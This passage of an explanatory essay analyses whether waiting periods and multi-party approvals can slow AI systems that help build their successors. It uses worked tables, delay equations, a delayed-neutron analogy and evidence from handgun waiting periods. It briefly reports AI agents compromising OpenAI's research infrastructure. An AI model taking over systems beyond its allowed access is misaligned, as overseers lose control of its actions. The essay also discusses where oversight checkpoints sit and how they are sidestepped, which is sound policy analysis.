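# Waiting periods and multi-party approvals as brakes on AI systems that build their successors

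## How AI helps to build AI, and where a check can be placed

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of artificial intelligence models to improve the next generation of models, which can then do the same for the one after. By 2026 this was routine at the largest AI developers. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models respectively, hand most of their programming and a growing part of their experiments to models their companies finished a few months earlier. Each new model is better at this work than the last, so the process can accelerate.

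*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety measures could catch up. Deliberately limiting how fast the ability of the best models rises, without stopping development, is usually called pacing. One way to pace development is friction, a rule that makes a developer wait for a set time or get the agreement of several separate parties before going on. A check slows only the work that has to pass through it, so whether friction can slow AI that helps to build AI depends first on how that work is done.

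### One turn of the loop

A turn begins when a developer finishes training a model. Training is a very large computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it does well at the tasks the developer set. The result is a file, and the developer can run thousands of copies of it at once.

Staff then start using the model, often before any public release. For example, a chart in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* marks the date employees got access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release date. Inside the company, the model works as an agent. It operates a computer, runs code, looks at the results and tries again, sometimes for hours, and it can start other agents to share the job.

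The research institute Epoch AI divides the making of a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability yet reached) into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts the company's use of agents by these phases. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August. Coding for research and infrastructure was the largest use in January and has grown since. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also rose notably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of use.

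Two examples from Anthropic show how AI helps to build AI. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two or three days. Anthropic also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speed-ups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

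The turn ends when the improvements go into the next training run. Most are modest, such as a method that gets more out of the same computing power, a test that catches bad behaviour early, or a fix that stops a cluster from crashing. When the new run finishes, staff have a better model to work with and the next turn starts. A generation is the time between completing one frontier model and completing the next.

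This loop is partial RSI because people still choose the goals, judge the results and decide what to scale up. In full RSI, the extreme case, each AI system builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described that possibility for future versions of Claude in a post that Axios quoted in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Usage varies, which causes confusion. In its essay, Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the full case and so can state that it has not arrived, although most of the essay's data describe the partial kind.

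The share of work done by people affects speed as well as control. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people do a tenth of the work at the old rate and machines do the rest in no time, the whole process runs at most ten times as fast. At Anthropic, agents have already produced so much code that human review became a bottleneck. Research can still speed up a great deal within this limit. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it. A rule that took effect only at full RSI would therefore come late.

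### Four places for a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where work must stop until a set time has passed, someone has given approval, or both. The loop has four natural places for one.

The earliest place for a check is before training starts. Reviewers cannot test the model yet, so they have to judge the plan: how much computing power, which methods, what security, and how the previous model behaved. This evidence is limited, but only this checkpoint deals with trouble during training itself, for which a check at the end would come too late. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that training ran on, then restored it under tighter restrictions.

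The next place for a check is just before internal use. The model exists by then, and a small group can examine it in isolation while the rest of the company keeps using older models. The new model's abilities don't contribute to further research until it passes the check.

A narrower check would apply only before a new model is used in capability research, meaning work intended to make future models more able. Staff could use the new model to look for security holes or to study its own faults, but not to design its successor. Safety work would get the better tool first, but the same skills serve both safety and capability research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. Similarly, a repaired training cluster helps whoever uses it next. The check would therefore have to separate uses by purpose, which is harder to observe than access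 to the model.

The last place for a check is before public release, where outsiders would expect to find one. A check there can protect customers and keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it does almost nothing to slow the loop, because release is not one of the loop's steps. Suppose a law made every developer wait six months between training a model and selling it. Staff could use the model from the first day, and with its help they might finish the next one before the first reached a single customer. The public would get each model later, but the models would improve at the same rate. A long enough block on sales would eventually slow development, though bluntly, by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power. Meanwhile, the company would keep its head start. Mink suggests in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that early access to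 new models, together with large budgets for running them, may already let the leading developers extend their lead.

Even a well-placed checkpoint holds back only the models it covers. In August 2026 OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used by Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved most of it to other classes of model, whose use rose by 17.2%. This made up about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of experimental computing hardly changed.

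### Two kinds of friction

A waiting period, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, is a checkpoint that opens after a fixed time. The delay lets testers try the model on more tasks and for longer, which matters because some faults appear only in long runs or after somebody thinks of the right question. It also lets engineers repair what the testers find before hundreds of colleagues depend on the model. OpenAI used a two-week pause in part of its training that summer for this second purpose, hardening its research environments and extending its monitoring. The checkpoint opens when the time runs out, regardless of the test results, unless somebody has the power to keep it closed.

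Multi-party approval means that work can proceed only when two or more separate people or bodies agree. Its first benefit is a second judgement from someone who does not share the developer's hurry or blind spots. An outside review of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 showed how much that can matter. In its public risk report of August, the company had stated that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then sent embedded evaluators, who had access like that of employees and could read the private version. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators. METR's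 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could publish that disagreement, but it had no vote on whether the work continued. Multi-party approval is also supposed to give reviewers a chance to refuse, which an outside opinion does not. For their approval to be worth much, reviewers also need time, since those who must answer the same afternoon can do little more than read the developer's summary.

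### How far the loop has closed

Most published figures measure how much work AI does inside the companies. Far fewer measure how much faster the models improve, which is what friction is meant to affect.

Anthropic's figures are mostly of the first sort. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that using Mythos Preview increased output fourfold, and the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

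Anthropic's essay relies on experiments for its evidence about research, as opposed to programming. In one, published in April 2026, agents running on Claude worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. A comparison of judgement in everyday research gives more reason for caution. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour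 and asked models to suggest a better next step. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. On a separate set of 127 moments when the human's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

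Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used for training) did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs of this.

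Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The number has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when overall progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

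OpenAI reports the same growth in use and gives more detail on where agents fail. In mid-August, its research organisation ran agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. That comes to 24.8 agent-hours per human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure adds together the running time of many agents working side by side, so it does not mean three days of human research. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

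OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November sequel with the same main title, groups the company's measures into inputs, process and outputs. Among the main results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. In summary, OpenAI said that humans remain central to AI development.

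### Whether more code means faster progress

Sceptics accept most of these counts but question how much they show about AI's contribution to research. Code is only one part of research, and people judge their own gains from AI badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI than without it. The follow-up suggests a speed-up, but METR (2026) considers it weak evidence, partly because developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the estimate is probably too low. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

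Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's output. If the new code is as good as the old, every standard economic model Kwa tried gives more than a doubling of effective output, though others at METR disagree. A reader commenting on Kwa's note pointed out that if coding once took half of a researcher's time, and research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then eliminating coding time could at most double the output of both. Yet Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so either they have learned to substitute code for other work, which would be a real gain, or much of the extra code is worth less than the old. Another commenter had seen the second possibility on a team that now tests many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

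METR's estimate avoids this objection because it starts from the models' scores, not from lines of code, but it is open to a different one. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun that year, notes that OpenAI's models had a very similar doubling of pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain that doubling. Epoch AI puts the rise in its index at 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off benefit a year later. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a milder alternative that also fits the chart, in which a single jump with the Mythos models is followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

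METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, but it credits AI with most of what has happened since. Its reasons for doing so are redacted. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that Anthropic's models now improve faster, but readers have to take METR's word for the cause. METR's judgment deserves some weight because of what its staff saw, but it can't settle the question for anyone else.

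If METR is right, the effect on researchers must be much more than twofold. Cotra reasons that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows at rate c and efficiency at rate m, the total grows at c + m. To double that rate while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at 2m + c, which is 2.5 to 3 times its old rate if c is between half of m and all of it. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 for uncertainty about AI's share. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally and the computing power is fixed, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. After allowing for the easy ideas running out sooner, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelvefold, though self-reports of this kind have a poor record.

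The loop might also slow by itself, because a tenfold gain in labour that only doubles progress means that experiments already hold researchers back a good deal. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that the doubling refutes the strongest claims about such bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, particularly if some methods show their value only in larger training runs. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR itself found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

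## What a delay does to a process that speeds itself up

When a developer must wait before using a new model in capability research, the research continues with an older model, so the developer loses only the extra speed the new one would have given. The resulting delay is shorter than the wait, whereas builders halted for two weeks by bad weather finish the house two weeks late. But the loss recurs in every generation, and each late model delays the start on the next. The total delay depends on the length of the wait and on how much each model speeds up research.

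### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a new frontier model takes 180 days of research at the original speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The developer has just finished model 1. With no waiting period, staff using model 1 work at twice the original speed and finish model 2 in 90 days. Model 2 doubles their speed again, so model 3 takes 45 days. Models 4 and 5 take 22.5 and 11.25 days, bringing the total for models 2 through 5 to about 169 days.

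If a rule bars anyone from using a model in capability research until 14 days after its completion, staff meanwhile use the newest model whose wait is over. For the first 14 days they work at the original speed and get through 14 of the 180 days' worth of research. They do the other 166 at twice that speed, which takes 83 days, so model 2 arrives after 97 days. During the next wait staff have model 1, so they do 28 days' worth of research in 14 days. The remaining 152 take 38 days at four times the original speed, so model 3 arrives 52 days after model 2. The next two generations take 29.5 and 18.25 days, which brings the total for all four to about 197 days.

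Anthropic has adopted a 14-day delay as an experiment, and 60 days is the lower end of the range that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed for the whole industry. The table also includes a nine-month (270-day) delay and, as a limiting case, a rule under which research never benefits from newer models.

| Wait | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
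| None | 90 | 45 | 22.5 | 11.25 | 169 |
| 14 days | 97 | 52 | 29.5 | 18.25 | 197 |
| 60 days | 120 | 75 | 45 | 30 | 270 |
| Nine months | 180 | 135 | 90 | 67.5 | 473 |
| Forever | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 720 |

A short formula covers the simple cases. Let W be the research a generation needs, in days at the original speed, D the wait, and s the factor by which each model speeds up research. Model n then gives a speed of s^n. While staff wait to use it, they work at the previous speed, s^(n−1), and complete D × s^(n−1) days' worth of research. What remains takes W/s^n − D/s days at the new speed. Adding back the wait gives the length of the generation:

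W/s^n + D(1 − 1/s)

The first term is the time the generation would take with no wait, and the second is the delay. With s = 2, the delay is half the wait. A 14-day wait therefore adds 7 days to each of the four generations, or 28 days in all.

The formula holds while a generation lasts at least as long as the wait. The 60-day row shows what happens when a generation is shorter. Staff finish model 3 on day 195. They can already use model 2, so they finish model 4 in 45 days, while model 3 is still waiting. The formula would have given 52.5 days, which is too long because the wait cannot remove more speed than model 3 would have added. Model 5 then takes 15 days at the old speed and, once model 3 is available, 15 days at the new one.

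Longer waits therefore add more total delay but less per day of waiting. Over these four generations, a 14-day wait adds two days of delay per day of waiting, a 60-day wait adds about 1.7, and a nine-month wait adds about 1.1.

The doubling is a strong assumption. METR's estimate for Anthropic is of a single doubling of pace, over a period in which the company finished more than one model. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on RSI, warns that improvement over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration, which also depends on resources and on how long each generation takes.

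If each model speeds up research by only 20%, a sixth of each wait becomes delay. Four generations then take 466 days with no wait, 475 with a 14-day wait and 506 with a 60-day wait. If each model made research ten times as fast, nine tenths of each wait would become delay. A waiting period therefore delays a developer only slightly while AI contributes little to research, and the delay grows as AI contributes more.

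### Two other estimates

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, made a simpler calculation of how much time Anthropic's 14-day wait could gain. It assumes six more generations before AI passes beyond human control, and no progress during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, or less than three months. Häggström chose these assumptions to favour the wait and still concluded that it would gain far too little time.

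The assumption of no progress during the wait makes a large difference. It would fit a rule that stopped all capability research for 14 days, but Anthropic's rule stops only the use of the new model, so work can continue with the older one. In the illustration, six generations after model 1 take 215 days instead of 177, a delay of 38 days, which is less than half of Häggström's 84. The two results would be close only if each model were so much better than the last that work done with the older one hardly mattered. So 84 days is a ceiling for six generations, as Häggström intended, and his criticism of the 14-day wait is stronger than his arithmetic suggests.

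The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found delays of a similar size with a more detailed model, which simulated the automation of AI research with and without waits. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, a later milestone, by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout this period would postpone them by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimates for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. The delay grows between the two milestones because later generations add to it, as in the table. Lifland's four weeks matches the table's 28 days partly by luck, since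 the two calculations cover different stretches of progress.

Other kinds of limit could gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine such a cap with a rule that research must use models some months old. They expect the cap to slow research immediately and the rule to matter more in the long term.

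### The same effect in continuous time

Real improvements do not all arrive in complete new models, so it helps to have a version without steps. Let x(t) be research capability at time t, and suppose that it grows in proportion to the capability that researchers had d days earlier:

x′(t) = a x(t − d)

Here x′ is the rate of growth and a is the strength of the feedback. With no delay, x grows exponentially at rate a. With a delay it still settles into exponential growth, at some lower rate λ. Putting x = e^(λt) into the equation gives λ = a e^(−λd), and multiplying both sides by d e^(λd) gives

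λd × e^(λd) = ad

The Lambert function W (unrelated to the W used above for research work) solves equations of this form. W(y) is the number w for which w × e^w = y, so λd = W(ad) and the growth rate is W(ad)/d.

Suppose that capability would double every 90 days with no delay. A 14-day delay lengthens the doubling time to 99 days, a 60-day delay to 125, and a nine-month delay to 215. If the feedback were ten times as strong, capability would double every nine days with no delay and every 32 days with a 60-day delay. The 60-day delay therefore makes the faster process take 3.6 times as long to double, compared with about 1.4 times for the slower one. When feedback is very strong, the growth rate given by the Lambert function rises only about as fast as the logarithm of the feedback strength. A developer that keeps adding researchers, human or artificial, therefore gains less speed from each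 addition unless it can also shorten the delay.

### Why a fixed delay rules out infinite growth

Some models of RSI predict faster-than-exponential growth. In these models, doubling capability more than doubles its rate of growth, and capability reaches infinity on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The equations must have stopped describing the world by that date, but they might describe it well for some time before then.

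Any fixed delay removes the singularity. Suppose x starts at 1 and grows according to x′(t) = x(t)². With no delay, x becomes infinite at time 1. Now suppose growth depends on the value one unit of time earlier, so that x′(t) = x(t − 1)², and x was 1 until the start. During the first unit of time, growth depends only on values from before the start, which are all 1, so x rises steadily from 1 to 2. During the second unit, growth depends on values from the first, none of which is above 2, and x reaches about 4.3. In each later interval, growth again depends on values that are already fixed and finite, so x stays finite at every finite time.

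x still grows very fast. It is about 13 at the end of the third unit of time and about 78 at the end of the fourth, and in the long run its number of digits roughly doubles with every unit.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result for a standard equation from the economics of innovation, adapted to a world where AI does all the research and ideas get harder to find. With the paper's example values and no delay, capability becomes infinite after 16.65 months. A three-month delay between an improvement and its use in research prevents this, but in the long run the logarithm of capability doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a tenfold gain over the starting level becomes a hundredfold gain after 6.4 months, a 10,000-fold gain after about 13, and a 100-million-fold gain after about 19. Li and colleagues stress that these numbers only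 illustrate the theorems.

Ord reaches the same conclusion by treating progress as a series of separate steps. The result depends on how long each turn of the feedback loop takes, from one improvement to its use in making the next. Capability can become infinite by a given date only if the loop turns infinitely many times before then, so the turns must shorten towards zero fast enough for their total time to be finite. In an early example that Ord credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

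The table's first row follows this pattern. The sum 90 + 45 + 22.5 + … never exceeds 180, so with no wait the developer would finish infinitely many models by day 180. With a 14-day wait, it has four by then, counting model 1, and eleven by day 230. The gaps between completed models can still become shorter than 14 days, because staff keep working with older models. But a completed model cannot help to build another for at least 14 days, which keeps the number completed by any given day finite.

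The theorem has limited practical value because physical limits would stop the growth anyway. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each loop takes could shrink to almost nothing, even with no rule, because some steps take a minimum amount of time. Growth can also be dangerous without tending towards infinity. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, society would face a decade of progress every year. People's ability to keep up depends on how long AI takes to pass through the range where it becomes dangerous, and a short delay may add only weeks to that time.

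### Delayed neutrons

The proof by Li and colleagues applies only if all the feedback passes through the delay, so it does not cover systems, such as nuclear reactors, that also have an undelayed path. Reactor designers rely on the difference between the two paths.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, which release more. Nearly all of these neutrons, called prompt neutrons, appear at once. A small share appears seconds later, as the fragments of the atom decay. In round textbook figures for uranium-235, 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed, by about 13 seconds on average. A prompt neutron in a typical reactor causes the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. Averaged over all neutrons, the time from one split to the next is about 0.085 seconds (0.65% of 13 seconds), some 850 times as long as with prompt neutrons alone.

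Suppose each generation of neutrons is 0.1% larger than the one before. If all the neutrons were prompt, there would be 10,000 generations a second, and the reactor's power would rise about 22,000-fold in that second. With the delayed neutrons, power rises by only one or two per cent a second, so operators and machinery have time to move the control rods. This works because the prompt neutrons cannot keep the reaction going on their own. They make up 99.35% of each generation, so without the delayed ones each generation would be about half a per cent smaller than the last instead of 0.1% larger, and the reaction would die out.

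If the excess passes roughly 0.65%, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction by themselves, a state engineers call prompt critical. At 0.75%, power would again rise more than ten-thousandfold in a second. The delayed neutrons still arrive after the same delay, but they no longer limit how fast power rises. According to *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026), the standard account of Chernobyl's final second is that the reactor became prompt critical.

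Pesce applies the comparison to AI. Training runs take months and chip factories take years, and these delays keep AI development slow enough for institutions to respond. A waiting period would add another delay. Improvements that take effect without a new model, such as better tools that an approved model writes for itself, are not delayed. Pesce points out that researchers are building systems that improve while in use, which would remove the months between training runs.

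It is unclear whether this path could sustain the loop alone. Some of these improvements go around the loop in seconds, but Ord expects them to run out quickly. An AI agent that keeps redesigning the software around a fixed model will probably make some gains and then stop improving it. If Ord is right, most of the feedback has to go through new models, where a wait can slow it. But a wait that covers only new models won't slow the main feedback if small upgrades to existing models are enough to sustain the loop.

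One flaw in the comparison weakens the case for waits. In a reactor, the delay only provides time for the control rods to bring the reaction down. A waiting period has no equivalent of the rods if it ends on schedule and nobody has the power to act on what testers found. The delayed share of neutrons is also fixed by nature and can be measured. As Pesce notes, the human checks in AI development are policy, and competition gives developers a reason to remove them.

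### What a delay leaves unchanged

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when AI's contribution to research becomes self-amplifying. In Burtsev's equations, a small gain in capability affects later progress in two ways. After a delay τ it makes research more productive, with a strength that depends on the possible gain, a, and on the fraction of it, χ, that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. The gain also uses up some of the easier ideas, so further progress gets harder, at a rate σ. Their ratio is the recursive reproduction number:

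R = χa/σ

R works like the reproduction number of a disease. When R is above 1, small gains lead to larger ones over successive cycles, and when it is below 1, their effects fade.

The delay τ does not appear in R, so changing it cannot turn a self-amplifying loop into one that dies down, or the reverse. The speed of research doesn't affect R either. More staff or computing power can produce rapid progress in a loop that isn't self-amplifying, and a self-amplifying loop may at first look like ordinary growth.

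The delay does change how fast the amplification runs. However much research a developer does per day, the rate cannot exceed ln R/τ, where ln is the natural logarithm. With R = 1.5 and a delay of half a year, which Burtsev considers plausible, the effect of a gain doubles about every 312 days at the maximum rate. If a 14-day wait simply adds to the delay, the doubling time becomes 336 days, and with a 60-day wait it becomes 415.

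Approval by reviewers could do more than a timer because reviewers can lower the fraction χ. If the model always goes into use after a wait, the gains arrive late but in full. If reviewers can reject a model, or require changes that remove part of its advantage, χ falls and so does R. At R = 1.5, they would have to stop more than a third of the gain from reaching later systems to bring the loop below the threshold. An undelayed path would make the threshold easier to cross. If one adds such a path to Burtsev's equation and its gain alone exceeds σ, amplification continues however long the wait is, as in a prompt-critical reactor.

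Burtsev's simulations also show that a delay gives little protection against strong feedback. They use two illustrative capability levels, labelled artificial general intelligence and artificial superintelligence. With no feedback from AI to research, progress from the first to the second takes 72 years. With the strongest feedback simulated, it takes 0.45 years, even though every improvement needs half a year to affect later research. This is shorter than the delay because improvements made before the first level was reached are still starting to affect research. Amplification stops as ideas run out, but only after both levels have been passed. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to show what is possible, and nobody has yet measured it in a real company.

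### What the illustration leaves out

A wait may build up unused capability that the developer can use later, although the table assumes that a wait only slows research. In an extreme example from the nine-month row, staff on day 405 have finished models 2, 3 and 4 but may still use only model 1. If the developer dropped the rule that day, research would immediately become eight times as fast, and model 5 would take 11 days instead of 68. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two conditions for fast catch-up growth after a limit on training: somebody suddenly lifts or evades the limit, and progress can largely return to where it would have been. A waiting period that stays in force avoids the worst of this problem because it releases models one at a time, but a long one that fails could release several together.

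During the wait, the developer can also install more chips, prepare data and plan experiments to run with the new model. If those preparations make the first weeks of use unusually productive, the developer recovers some of the lost time, and the delay is smaller than the table suggests. The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause which ends before the most critical period may leave no more time during that period, and possibly less.

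A developer might also respond by making fewer, larger models, to wait less often. Ord worries that larger jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from systems of intermediate ability. In the illustration, combining two generations into one never saves time, because staff go without the intermediate model's help. With no wait, the same progress takes 56 days longer. The difference falls to 46 days with a 14-day wait, 30 days with a 60-day wait, and about 23 days with a nine-month wait. Long waits therefore reduce the time a developer loses by taking large jumps instead of small steps, and any fixed burden of getting a model approved would also favor large jumps.

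Finally, research speed in the table keeps doubling without requiring more computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) describes a model in which better algorithms depend on experiments, which require computing power. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that software alone won't cause an explosion, so it cannot show that the need for computing power would prevent one.

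Training also takes time that faster research may not shorten. If every generation in the table needed a further 60 days for training, the first four would take 409 days with no wait and 437 with a 14-day wait. The wait would still add 28 days, but to a much slower process. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that the time between starting a project and deploying its product will grow as developers use more computing power. Such lead times slow the loop without anyone enforcing them. But if the next training run cannot start until a new data centre is ready, a wait that ends before then may add no delay.

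## What waiting periods have achieved in other fields

Whether a waiting period is worth the delay depends on what happens during it. Waiting periods for AI models are too new to have a track record. Older ones apply to handgun buyers, merging companies, influenza researchers and stock traders, and economists have measured the effects of several of them.

### Handgun purchases

In some US states, a person who buys a handgun must wait before taking it home, typically for two to seven days. The wait starts at purchase and ends without anyone's permission. The police may check the buyer's background in the meantime, but the main argument for the wait does not depend on the check. Rage and suicidal despair often pass quickly, so someone who bought a gun while feeling either may no longer want to use it when the wait ends.

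*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. It compares the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change over the same years in other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes national trends and any fixed differences between states. The study also adjusts for poverty, income, alcohol consumption, age and, separately, background checks. Waits reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or 36 a year in an average state. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, so killers do not seem to have switched weapons.

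A state that chooses to adopt a waiting period may be changing its policing at the same time, though. The federal Brady Act provided a better test because it imposed waits on states that had not chosen them. From February 1994, it required background checks on people buying handguns from licensed dealers, with a five-day wait to give local police time for the check. Many states already had a wait or used an instant check, so the Act created new waits in only 19 states. In data for 1990 to 1998, the estimate was again 17%. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that policing or drug use could still have changed differently from state to state.

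In November 1998 an instant national background check replaced the federal waiting period, and many states dropped their own waiting periods because the police no longer needed the time. If the 17% estimate is right, those states gave up a policy that worked. The estimate measures the effect of the delay alone, separate from that of the background check.

The same study's results for suicide were less stable. Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11% in the main analysis, but the finding did not hold when each state was allowed its own long-term trend. Later studies have mostly found clearer effects on suicide than on homicide. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study in *The Economic Journal*, covering 1990 to 2013, that found substantially fewer gun suicides, no matching rise in other suicides, and no effect on homicides. Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm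 Suicides in the U.S*, estimate a 12% fall in gun suicides and also find no switch to other methods. *Gun Control Laws Linked To Lower Firearm Suicide Rates* (2026) reports a similar figure, 13%, published in *JAMA Network Open*.

The fifth edition of the research organisation RAND's review of gun policy (RAND, 2026) draws on 207 studies. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate, one step below its top rating. RAND found only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides, the outcome behind the 17% figure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024), a separate RAND analysis of deaths from 1979 to 2019, found that the effects of single gun laws were generally small and uncertain. It is therefore fairly likely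 that waiting periods save lives, but 17% may well be too high.

Waiting periods for gun purchases can be less effective near states without them. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* summarises a 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley, who found that waiting periods reduced gun suicides by about 5% and all suicides by 2%. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. According to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*, six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for all firearms in January 2024, and four more states had them for certain types. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. Some other states have licensing laws that cause a delay in practice.

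### Company mergers

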